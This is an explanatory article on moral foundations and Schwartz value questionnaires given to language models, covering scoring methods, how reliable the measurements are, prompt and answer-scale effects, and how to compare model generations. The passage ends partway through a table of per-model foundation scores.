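# Moral foundations and Schwartz value profiles across generations of language models

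## What do moral foundations and Schwartz value questionnaires measure?

Moral foundations theory and Schwartz's theory of basic values are psychological accounts of what people care about, and researchers have used each in hundreds of studies. Moral foundations theory classifies the considerations people use to judge right and wrong, such as whether an act caused suffering or betrayed a group. The theory of basic values, developed by the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz, classifies the broad goals people pursue in life, such as security, pleasure or the welfare of others. For both, respondents rate a few dozen short statements. Researchers combine the ratings into one score per foundation or value, and the pattern of scores is the respondent's profile.

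Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics*. They treat a model's "values" as regular patterns in its output and make no claim about an inner life. A model's default profile is the one it gives when it hasn't been told to play a person or a group. Developers keep releasing new models, and whether the default profile stays the same from one release to the next has to be tested. Testing this requires some knowledge of the questionnaires, because several of them use the same names for different things.

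### Moral foundations theory

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 to explain why people everywhere make moral judgments yet disagree so sharply about what is moral. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) cites the well-known case of Brahmins in India, who considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Western cultures see nothing wrong in either. Haidt and Joseph searched evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology for a small set of intuitions from which cultures could build such different rules, and settled on five.

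Care concerns suffering and harm. Fairness covers cheating, unjust treatment and the denial of rights. Loyalty concerns standing by one's group, and authority concerns deferring to legitimate superiors and tradition. Purity, which some papers call sanctity, concerns bodily and spiritual contamination and is the source of the Brahmin rules.

The list of five moral foundations was always open to revision. The theory's founders later wrote that a candidate foundation should be common in people's judgments of others, trigger an automatic emotional reaction, appear in many cultures, show signs of innate preparation, and fit an existing evolutionary model. Some researchers have since added liberty, the concern with coercion and domination.

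Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations because they hold groups together. Graham, Haidt and Nosek reported in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) that liberals rely more on the individualizing foundations than on the binding ones, while conservatives rely on all five more evenly. This political difference is one reason language models' scores attract attention.

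Grouping the foundations into two clusters is convenient but loses information. When the questionnaire's developers compared statistical models of people's answers, five separate factors fitted better than two. The clusters also depend on the population. Atari and colleagues note that the individualizing and binding foundations form two disconnected groups in American data, whereas all five form one dense network in Iranian data. An average over the binding foundations can therefore obscure a fall in loyalty when purity stays steady, so it is better to look at the three separately where a study permits it.

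### Three instruments for the foundations

The oldest instrument in common use is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ-30) by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), which most studies cite from its 2011 validation paper. It has two parts of fifteen scored items each. In the first, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the second, they agree or disagree with moral statements. Two further items, including one on whether being good at maths is relevant to morality, serve only to detect inattentive respondents. Each foundation has six scored items, three from each part, so its score ranges from 0 to 30 as a total or from 0 to 5 as an average.

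The successor, MFQ-2, has 36 statements in a single format. Atari and colleagues began with 116 candidate statements, tested them on samples from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and then tested the best 50 in 19 populations before choosing the final set. In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, from 2015, respondents instead rate how wrong concrete acts are. Each vignette describes in one sentence an act that violates one foundation and, as far as possible, no other.

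| Instrument | What respondents rate | Scale | One item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ-30, relevance part | How much a consideration counts in judging right and wrong | 0 to 5 | Whether the act left somebody in emotional pain (care) |
| MFQ-30, agreement part | Agreement with a moral statement | 0 to 5 | Every child should learn to respect authority (authority) |
| MFQ-2 | How well a statement describes them or their opinions | 1 to 5 | Equal incomes would spare society some of its problems (equality) |
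| Vignettes | How wrong an act is | 0 to 4 | An employee jokes with competitors about his own company's bad year (loyalty) |

The relevance part of the MFQ-30 measures roughly what a respondent believes about how she makes moral judgments. She may rate loyalty as extremely relevant and still be lenient towards a specific act of disloyalty described in a vignette. The agreement part is closer to an opinion poll, with items on pride in one's country's history, inherited wealth and the roles of men and women. Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance format from the MFQ-2 because it made the scales less consistent and because some researchers had used those items alone, a practice they advise against.

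They had other complaints about the older questionnaire. Its five-factor structure fitted the data less well than psychologists normally require, answers to the six items for each foundation often correlated poorly, and response patterns in a study of 27 countries differed too much to compare scores safely across populations. These problems with human respondents are a reason for caution when giving the questionnaire to language models.

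The most awkward change for comparisons over time is that the MFQ-2 replaces the fairness scale with two others. Equality is the intuition that people should receive equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality is the intuition that rewards should match merit or contribution. The two are not opposites, since a person can want hard work to be rewarded and also want less inequality. Nearly all the equality items concern equal shares of money, resources or rewards. In the MFQ-30, only one of the six fairness items, on inheritance, is about the distribution of wealth, and the others concern unfair treatment, rights and justice. A respondent with the same views throughout could therefore score near the top on MFQ-30 fairness and in the middle on MFQ-2 equality. If one study reports high fairness for an older model and another reports middling equality for its successor, the difference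 could come entirely from the questionnaires.

The meanings of the foundations change again in the vignettes. The fairness items are about cheating and free riding, the loyalty items are mostly about people who let their group down in public, and the purity items all involve something physically disgusting. In the two questionnaires, purity also includes chastity, and in the MFQ-30 it includes acting in a way that God would approve of. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) uses 116 of the vignettes, including some on liberty and some in which a person breaks only a social convention, such as by refusing to replace an old rotary phone. The social convention vignettes serve as a control, because a respondent who condemns them too is probably harsh in general.

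### Schwartz's theory and the circle of values

Values, in Schwartz's sense, are beliefs about desirable goals that hold across situations and guide people's choices. He distinguishes ten by the motivation behind them, and he groups them into four higher-order types, which Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) set out with definitions in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*:

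- Self-transcendence: universalism (understanding and protection for all people and for nature) and benevolence (the welfare of those close to oneself).
- Conservation: tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion), conformity (restraint of impulses and actions) and security (safety and stability).
- Self-enhancement: power (status and control over people and resources) and achievement (personal success through competence).
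- Openness to change: hedonism (pleasure), stimulation (novelty and excitement) and self-direction (independent thought and action).

Schwartz's theory also describes how the ten values relate to each other. It places them around a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Self-transcendence values are opposite self-enhancement values, and openness to change is opposite conservation. Schwartz (2022) gives power against universalism and tradition against hedonism as conflicts that people nearly everywhere experience. Someone who seeks control over others, for example, will keep meeting situations in which equal concern for everybody would require giving up that control. People can approve of both values in the abstract, but they have to favour one when they act.

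Researchers can also use the circle as a rough check on their results. If a model's priorities have really moved towards universalism, the neighbouring value, benevolence, should tend to rise too, and the opposing value, power, should tend to fall. If one value jumps while its neighbours and opposites don't change, the jump looks more like noise.

Schwartz saw the circle of values as a continuum, so the number of values it is divided into is partly a matter of convenience. In the refined theory, Schwartz and his co-authors (2012) divided it into nineteen. They split universalism into three values (tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and protection of nature) and self-direction, power, security, conformity and benevolence into two each. They also added humility and face (the wish to protect one's public image). Researchers can combine the nineteen values into the original ten, and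 often do to compare their results with older work.

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* introduces several questionnaires that Schwartz developed for the theory. The oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), measures values directly. Respondents read abstract terms, each with a short gloss, and rate how important each is as a guiding principle in their own life. The Portrait Values Questionnaires (PVQ) are indirect. Respondents read a brief description of a person, such as a woman who cares about being creative and having new ideas (self-direction), and rate how similar they are to her, without having to think about "values". The PVQ-40 has forty portraits for the ten values. Its revision for the refined theory, the PVQ-RR, has 57, three for each of the nineteen values.

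The PVQ-RR answer scale runs from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". It deliberately includes only two options that express dissimilarity, because most people find most of the portraits at least somewhat like themselves. Raw scores therefore tend to cluster at the upper end, and some respondents rate everything higher than others do.

### Centred scores

To deal with this habit, researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from his or her score for each value:

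centred score of a value = (mean rating of that value's items) − (mean rating of all items)

Schwartz's reason for centring scores, as quoted by Borg and Bardi, is that behaviour and attitudes depend on trade-offs between values, so researchers need to measure how important a value is relative to the others. A positive centred score means that the respondent rates the value above their own average.

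This matters when a new model replaces an old one. Suppose a short questionnaire covers four values with the same number of items each, and the new model rates every item exactly one point lower than the old one did.

| Value | Older model, raw | Newer model, raw | Older model, centred | Newer model, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | 5 | +2 | +2 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
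| Security | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Power | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Mean of all items | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The new model's priorities are identical to the old one's, even though its raw score for benevolence has dropped from 6 to 5. A headline that the new model cares less about others would therefore be wrong. The model is only less inclined to pick high numbers, and a different wording of the instructions might be enough to cause that.

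With equally many items per value, centred scores always add up to zero, so one cannot rise unless another falls. Suppose instead that the newer model lowers benevolence to 5 and leaves the other three ratings at 5, 3 and 2. The overall mean is now 3.75. Centred benevolence falls from +2 to +1.25, as it should, but self-direction, security and power each rise by 0.25 although their ratings haven't changed. Centred scores also cannot show whether a model's ratings have risen or fallen overall. Schwartz's manual for the PVQ-RR, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), therefore recommends centring for some analyses and not for others.

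The MFQ-30 scoring sheet has no such step; each foundation's score is the sum of its six answers. A general shift towards lower answers would therefore look like a decline in all five foundations. The gap between the individualizing and binding scores is less affected, since an equal drop in every item leaves it unchanged.

### Why use both?

The two kinds of questionnaire overlap. Atari and colleagues report that people with high authority scores on the MFQ-30 also tend to respect tradition, and that those with high fairness scores tend to value social justice, which Schwartz would classify as universalism. But moral foundations items concern what makes an act right or wrong, including the acts of strangers, while Schwartz's items concern what a person "cherishes or finds important in life" (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024, *AI Psychometrics*). Somebody may think disobedience is wrong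 without having a strong wish for an orderly life.

Each questionnaire also measures things the other doesn't. Achievement, pleasure and excitement have no corresponding moral foundation, and purity has no exact match on Schwartz's circle. A respondent can give all five foundations the top score, but centred Schwartz scores force a ranking of the values. If authority fell on the moral foundations questionnaire and conformity and tradition fell on the Schwartz questionnaire, the two results together would be better evidence of a real shift than either alone.

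### How a language model takes the test

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software uses these probabilities to build an answer one token at a time. If it always picks the most probable token, the same prompt should produce the same text every time. It can also pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how much the text varies. Chatbots normally pick at random, so a model may rate the same item 4 on one occasion and 5 on the next.

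The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, articles and websites. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Shown a questionnaire item, it may write another item instead of answering. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to produce answers like the examples they provide. In preference optimization, people or other models compare alternative answers, and training makes the preferred ones more likely than the rejected ones. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A new model generation may differ from the last in any of these stages, so we can't identify the cause of a change in profile from the profiles alone.

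Researchers give these questionnaires to language models in several ways. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave the whole PVQ-RR to each of four chatbots (Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) in August 2023, ten times in separate browser tabs, and averaged the results. Kirgis sent one vignette per prompt and told the model to reply with a single digit. The choice matters because a model's next token depends on everything already in the conversation, so when all 57 items are in one prompt, a high rating near the top of the form can influence later ratings. Separate prompts prevent this, but they also remove the context in which a human would fill in the form.

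Repetition takes care of the randomness. Kirgis averaged ten independent queries per vignette for most models, and Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the MFQ-2 fifty times for each combination of model and culture. Where a developer discloses the probabilities of the answer tokens, a researcher can skip the repetition and compute the expected rating directly:

expected rating = (first digit × its probability) + (second digit × its probability) + …

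If a model gives the digit 4 a probability of 70%, 3 a probability of 20% and 2 a probability of 10%, the expected rating is 2.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.6. Kirgis calculated ratings this way from the three most probable answers, but could do so only for xAI's models and for those OpenAI models that do not reason at length before answering. For the rest he used the ten queries, whose average approximates the same expected rating. His printed formula does not rescale the three probabilities to add up to 100%, so any probability on other tokens slightly lowers the score.

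Pellert and colleagues used smaller models of an earlier type, which classify whether one sentence follows from another. For each item, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each verbal answer option instead of having it generate text. The procedure is deterministic and the models are open, so anyone can repeat it, but it is very different from asking a chatbot for a number. On the PVQ-RR, most of these models scored low on most values at once, which is hard to interpret without centring.

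The instructions that come before the items can matter as much as the items. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues told each chatbot that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, then had it rate how well each portrait matched the style those creators wanted. In the standard PVQ-RR, people rate how similar each portrait is to themselves. A model's answer to the altered question may depend more on what its training text contains about the company than on the values that show in its ordinary replies. Münker prompted the model to represent the inhabitants of a named country, so the resulting profiles are not default profiles.

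## How large must a difference between two model versions be to count as a change?

A difference should exceed the variation that appears when researchers test the same version twice, or test it with slightly different instructions, so no fixed number of points works for every comparison. A drop in benevolence from 4.1 to 3.8 between one version and its successor means little if the same version's score can vary that much. Several studies have measured this variation, and in some cases it is as large as the difference between models from rival companies.

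### Scores, orderings and rankings

A profile can change in several ways: a single score can rise or fall, the order of a model's own values can change (security might overtake benevolence), or the model's rank among other models can change, say from third to twelfth out of twenty on purity. One of these can happen without the others. If all of a model's ratings drop by the same amount, the order of its values stays the same. A model can also fall in the ranking without changing its answers if developers release new models that score higher.

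Rankings are especially unreliable in the middle of the table, where small differences separate many models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, ranked twenty models in each of several decision roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but mid-table models moved by 9 to 14 places, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, went from 4th to 18th on one of the two value scales. A fall of ten places between two generations would therefore be very weak evidence that a model's values had changed.

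Individual scores depend on the prompt's wording. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that when the wording varied, PVQ-40 scores had a standard deviation of 9.3% of their mean. For a value with an average rating of 4, that is nearly 0.4 points on a six-point scale. The overall shape of the profile was more stable in that study. For each of ten models, value scores from the English and Chinese versions of the questionnaire correlated at .95 or higher.

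### Changing only the topic of conversation

Psychologists measure the stability of people's values in two ways, and *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) applies both to language models. Ipsative stability is how well one person's values keep their order of priority, such as whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. Researchers rank Jack's values on two occasions and correlate the two rankings. Rank-order stability is how well the people in a population keep their order on a single value, such as whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does. Researchers rank the people on that value on two occasions and correlate those rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the order stayed the same, and 0 means that the first order doesn't help predict the second.

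Studies of humans compare two points in time, but Kovač and colleagues compared conversations on different topics. They had each of 21 models chat briefly with a second copy of itself, which played a human user, about a joke, a poem, a chess opening, a grammar correction or the Battle of Hastings. They then asked each PVQ-40 item separately, as the user's next message. The topics have little to do with values, so a model with settled priorities should have given the same ones after all five.

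The stability of value profiles varied widely between models. Among models without an assigned persona, ipsative stability was .84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and .73 for Qwen-72B, but only .47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and .17 for its base model. For reference, Kovač and colleagues give human figures of .66 between the ages of 10 and 12 and .59 between 20 and 28. The comparison favors the models, because the humans had years in which to change, while only the small talk differed for the models.

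When the models played characters such as Gandalf or Marilyn Monroe, rank-order stability never exceeded about .5, against .57 and .66 in the human studies. For default profiles, ipsative stability, or how consistently a model ranks its own values, matters more. Every fine-tuned model was more stable than its own base model. A researcher who tests an unstable older model and a stable newer one once each may therefore find that they rank values differently, even though the older model never had a settled ranking.

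These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones also respond to context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models. They posed each choice either by itself or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The writing task altered the choices far more than paraphrasing or temperature did. The models' broad priorities mostly stayed the same, but the implied exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. More capable models were not necessarily more stable. In the tests of preferences between countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least.

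### Repeating the vignettes within five hours

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026), kept the instructions constant and simply repeated the test. They gave 90 Moral Foundations Vignettes to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3, five times each, and shuffled the vignettes into a new order for each round. Their main measure was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between vignettes and not from fluctuation between rounds. It ranged from .51 for Gemini to .77 for GPT-4. The results for separate foundations differed much more:

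| Foundation | Least repeatable model | Most repeatable model |
|---|---|---|
| Care | .42 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | .77 (Grok 3) |
| Fairness | .68 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | .84 (DeepSeek V3) |
| Loyalty | .05 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | .57 (Claude) |
| Authority | .22 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | .58 (DeepSeek V3) |
| Purity | .60 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | .90 (Grok 3) |

Loyalty and authority are the least repeatable, which is unfortunate for anyone who wants to know whether the binding foundations have lost weight. Averaging over several rounds helps, by a standard formula in which *r* is the reliability of one round and *k* the number of rounds:

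reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For Gemini's ratings as a whole, five rounds raise the reliability from .51 to .84. For its loyalty ratings, five rounds raise it only from .05 to .20, and reaching .80 would take 78 rounds. The figure of .05 means that Gemini's ratings do not reliably show which acts of disloyalty it treats as worse. Its average over all the loyalty vignettes could still be fairly steady, because an intraclass correlation is low whenever a model rates all the vignettes about equally, which leaves few lasting differences to detect.

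Oliver and colleagues ran all five rounds within five hours, so their study measured repeatability and can't show whether a model's profile holds for months. There is less evidence over longer periods. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) reports that eight models made the same choice in 91.7% to 98.6% of repeated dilemmas after three to four weeks. That interval can't be right for two of the models, because Lee first accessed them only days before the paper appeared. In the same paper, when each model wrote five different stories around the same conflict, it made the same choice in all five only 57% to 69% of the time.

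Results can also depend on how prompts reach the model. Oliver and colleagues typed theirs into the public chat windows, whereas many researchers use an application programming interface (API), through which software sends prompts directly. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of everyday moral disputes, a reasoning version of GPT-5.4 had a test-retest agreement of 95.6% through the API and 90.6% through the chat interface. Claude Haiku showed little difference between the two on most tests. If one study tests the old model through a chat window and another tests the new one through an API, some of the difference in results may come from the way the prompts were sent.

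### Reversing the answer scale

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, give the clearest example of a large difference with no change in the model. They tested six open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public: a small version of Google's Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and two Norwegian models called NorMistral. They compared these with 1,282 Norwegians from a 2021 web panel. Each foundation's score is the sum of six ratings from 1 to 6, so it lies between 6 and 36. They asked one item per prompt, rescaled the probabilities the model gave to the rating digits so that they added up to 100%, and used these to calculate an expected rating.

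Andersen and Dichas first checked whether the models were answering the questions at all. They used the MFQ-30's two unscored items, which have obvious answers. The first is about maths, and the second is about whether doing good is better than doing bad. A respondent passed by answering in the lower half of the scale on the first and in the upper half on the second. Of the humans, 92.2% passed, and every model with a lower probability of passing was excluded. Gemma 4 and the two Qwen3 models met this threshold, but Qwen2.5-1.5B and both NorMistral models did not.

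The models that failed the check had profiles close to the human average on every foundation because they gave much the same answer to every item, and that answer happened to lie near the human means. Without the check, someone comparing Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen3-14B might have concluded that the profiles of Qwen models had moved away from those of ordinary Norwegians.

To express the similarity to humans in one number, Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance:

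*d*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

Here **x** is the list of the model's five foundation scores and **μ** the list of human averages. The matrix **Σ** records how much each foundation varies among the respondents and how strongly each pair varies together. With one foundation, *d*² is the square of the number of standard deviations between the model's score and the human mean. Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care, where the human mean is 26.7 and the standard deviation 4.2, so it was 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and *d*² for care alone would be 2.25.

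When several foundations are compared, the correlation between them affects the distance. Gemma 4 was also about 1.7 standard deviations above the human mean on fairness. Norwegians who score high on care tend to score high on fairness, so this combination is not very unusual, and the two foundations together give a *d*² of about 3.1. A model equally far above the mean on care but equally far *below* it on fairness would get about 12.8, because few people answer like that. For comparison, the respondents' own squared distances from the mean average five, one for each foundation.

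The researchers then reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement or relevance and 6 the weakest, and converted the answers back before scoring. This should not change an attentive respondent's profile.

| Model | *d*², usual scale | *d*², reversed scale | *d*² of the two profiles averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 |
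| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | failed the attention check | none |

Reversing the response scale reduced Gemma 4's distance from the Norwegian average from 5.42 to 2.80 and its care score from 34.7 to about 31. Had the two distances come from successive generations of Gemma, the newer model would have seemed much closer to Norwegian morality. The scale can also change which of two models looks more human. Gemma 4 is closer to the human average than Qwen3-14B when both use the same scale, but Qwen3-14B on the reversed scale (4.42) is closer than Gemma 4 on the usual one (5.42). Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the attention check fell from 99% to 30% under the reversed scale, which suggests that it was responding more to the position of the digits than to their meaning.

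Andersen and Dichas could not tell which direction was closer to a model's real profile, so they averaged the two. This is sensible, but it removes the error only if the bias is equally strong in both directions. In the averaged profiles, Gemma 4 scored about six points above the humans on care and fairness and close to them on the binding foundations. Like the humans, it scored higher on both individualizing foundations than on all three binding ones, but the gap was roughly twice as large. Qwen3-14B exceeded the humans by less on care and fairness, and it scored 26.7 on purity, against 20.0 for the humans. Qwen3-8B, on the usual scale only, also scored high on purity and was below the human mean on care. A difference in order that appears in two sizes of the same generation, as this one does, is harder to attribute to the format than a difference in the size of the gap.

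A few sentences of instruction had a similar effect to reversing the scale. When the prompt described an average Norwegian survey respondent, without giving any scores, Gemma 4's *d*² fell from 3.65 to 2.05 and Qwen3-14B's from 6.26 to 2.37. Qwen3-8B, given the same description, passed the attention check in both directions. An attempt to steer the models by altering their internal activations mostly flattened their profiles. Chat products also come with hidden instructions, which a company can revise without releasing a new model.

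### What else changes with the release date

Even a perfect questionnaire would compare generations that differ in more than age. Model lines contain small, cheap models and large flagships, and the mix changes over the years. Newer models also often reason at length before they answer. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) shows how much these differences can matter. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as naming a tree, a fruit or a virtue, eight times each, and scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with everyone else's. The test doesn't measure moral values, but its treatment of generations is a good example for studies that do.

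Pooling all the models could produce a false trend if the companies with the most conventional models also had the most recent ones. Parikh therefore looked for a trend within each of six model lines, covering 58 models, and compared it with the results of shuffling the release order at random. Later releases gave more conventional answers. The correlation between release order and unusualness was −0.27, and only about 4% of random shuffles produced one as strong. When he separated the small models from the flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily explain (*p* = .42). Much of the apparent trend may have come from comparing flagships with small models, such as an early Gemini Pro with a later Gemini Flash.

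The pooled figure also hides opposite movements. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional, while the newest generation of Claude partly reversed the trend. Leaving Claude out restores a clear correlation of −0.40, but Parikh made that cut after seeing the data, which can produce a trend by selection, and treats the result as exploratory.

Reasoning mode also had a large effect. Among 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Comparing an older model without reasoning to a newer one with it therefore confounds the effect of the model version with that of reasoning. Parikh also requested a temperature of 0, but the setting had no effect on 47 of the 105 models as served, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Studies that report "temperature 0" for such models still need repeated runs to account for randomness.

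Parikh compared the answers 41 still-available models gave in July with those they gave in September and October. The pooled answers from the two periods differed no more than two random halves of the same data differed from each other. A few months between testing two models may therefore matter less than the settings, although Parikh's questions were about trees and cheeses rather than moral values.

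Once a company withdraws a model, outside researchers can no longer test it, and no statistical method can solve that problem. Only 31 of Parikh's 96 prompts, for instance, have answers from Claude 3 Haiku. For many early commercial models, only the published scores are available, obtained with whatever wording and answer format the researchers chose at the time.

### Comparing generations with a no-drift reference

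Because open-weight models remain available, *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) could directly compare three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. All twelve models received the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks, with three prompt templates. The benchmarks cover truthfulness, social bias and safety, not moral foundations or Schwartz values. Benchmark scores rose or fell by an average of 8.00 percentage points from one generation to the next.

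That number needs a comparison, because average absolute differences are never zero. Two identical models would also get slightly different scores through luck. Fan and colleagues estimated how different in four steps:

1. For each line, benchmark and template, they pooled the three generations and computed a single rate of correct answers.
2. They assumed that all three generations had exactly this rate, so that there was no real drift.
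3. They drew random scores on that assumption and calculated the average change between neighbouring generations.
4. They repeated the simulation 5,000 times.

Without any drift, the average change would have been 2.22 points. The observed change was 3.6 times as large. Some generations were bigger than their predecessors, which could explain part of the change, but the average was still 7.68 points when Fan and colleagues included only transitions between models of the same size.

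The simulation behind this reference treats the templates and generations as independent, but the same models answered the same items throughout, so the true noise could be somewhat smaller or larger. Fan and colleagues therefore present the ratio as a description, not a significance test. Large changes also do not amount to a trend, since nearly half of them were declines. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%, so a comparison of only two consecutive generations would have missed the reversal.

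For a values questionnaire, an estimate of how much scores vary when the model has not changed would also have to include variation from reversed scales and reworded instructions, which can be much larger than variation from random sampling. Trends that readers piece together from separate studies have no such estimate, because the format and settings usually changed along with the model. Those trends deserve weight mainly when the difference is large, recurs in several model lines and alters the order of the foundations or values. Scores may also differ because newer models have memorized the items or acquired different answering habits, and even a real change in scores may not mean a change in behaviour.

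A fair comparison of generations needs:

- the same items, wording, scoring and access channel for every version, with exact version names and test dates;
- repeated runs and at least two answer formats per version, to show how much each version varies by itself;
- an attention check in every format;
- models of similar size, with reasoning either on for all or off for all;
- at least three generations per line, and a decision before the analysis about which lines to include;
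- results for each foundation or value, together with their order;
- raw answers saved before the developer retires the model.

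## Has the emphasis on care and fairness been stable?

Care and fairness are the two highest-scoring foundations in almost every published default profile on the MFQ-30, from GPT-3 to the models of 2026, and their scores have mostly stayed high. Their lead over loyalty, authority and purity has been less stable. It varies widely between models, and it grew in the few cases where one study tested both a model and its successor.

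### GPT-3 and PaLM

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the MFQ-30 to Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie, and the larger DaVinci2 and DaVinci3). They left out a fifth version, Ada, because its replies were often unrelated to the question. To get usable answers, they listed the six options in the prompt and added an example, "The sky is blue" followed by one of the options. Because a model might copy the option in the example, they varied that option at random, asked each item 50 times and kept the most common answer.

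The paper charts the foundation scores but describes only DaVinci2's in words. DaVinci2, a GPT-3 model, already rated fairness and care highest and authority lowest, though the five scores were fairly close together. When the researchers put random dialogue from books before the questions, its fairness score hardly changed, while its care score varied more.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared each model with liberals, moderates and conservatives in three samples: anonymous internet users, American students and Korean students. They measured the distance between a model and a group by adding up the absolute differences between the model's five scores and the group's averages.

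| Model | Closest human group | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage | American conservatives | 2.60 |
| Curie | Korean conservatives | 3.50 |
| DaVinci2 | Anonymous conservatives | 1.23 |
| DaVinci3 | Korean moderates | 1.82 |
| PaLM | Korean conservatives | 0.90 |

PaLM's distance works out to an average of 0.18 points per foundation, and Curie's to 0.70. Four of the five models came closest to a conservative group, although later chatbots have a reputation for being liberal. DaVinci2's flat profile explains much of its closeness to conservatives, who also weight the five foundations more evenly than liberals do.

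The paper concludes that DaVinci3, which its authors believed OpenAI had trained with human feedback, was further from people than DaVinci2. This is true for the closest match, but averaged over all nine groups, DaVinci3's distance is slightly smaller (2.81 against 2.90).

### Questionnaire scores by model

Two later studies print figures for 18 more models. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, used the MFQ-2. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used the MFQ-30. Most of their study concerns models that play characters, but they also tested 15 models without any persona. The table combines these results with DaVinci2's, roughly in order of release. The letters stand for the protocols:

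- A: Abdulhai and colleagues, MFQ-30, scale 0 to 5, most common of 50 answers per item.
- B: Aksoy, MFQ-2, scale 1 to 5, average of 100 runs in each of four languages (English, French, Spanish and Russian).
- C: Costa and colleagues, MFQ-30, scale 0 to 5, average of ten answers per item at a temperature of 0.1.

Only rows with the same letter are comparable. For protocol B, the fairness column gives equality (E) and proportionality (P). The last column, calculated here for protocol C, is the lead of the individualizing foundations:

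lead = (care + fairness) / 2 − (loyalty + authority + purity) / 3

| Model | Protocol | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | A, MFQ-30 | top two | top two | – | lowest | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | B, MFQ-2 | 4.70 | E 2.66, P 4.23 | 3.81 | 3.58 | 3.37 | – |
| GPT-4o | C, MFQ-30 | 4.42 | 4.28 | 2.26 | 2.35 | 1.83 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | B, MFQ-2 | 4.64 | E 2.59, P 4.00 | 3.67 | 3.59 | 3.47 | – |
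| GPT-4o mini | C, MFQ-30 | 5.00 | 4.73 | 2.98 | 3.18 | 3.32 | 1.7 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | B, MFQ-2 | 3.97 | E 2.66, P 3.43 | 3.14 | 3.26 | 2.84 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | B, MFQ-2 | 4.04 | E 2.42, P 3.54 | 3.36 | 3.43 | 2.79 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | C, MFQ-30 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 2.55 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | C, MFQ-30 | 4.17 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.07 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | C, MFQ-30 | 4.12 | 4.83 | 3.37 | 2.93 | 2.28 | 1.6 |
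| GPT-4.1 | C, MFQ-30 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | C, MFQ-30 | 4.50 | 4.72 | 2.57 | 2.32 | 1.37 | 2.5 |
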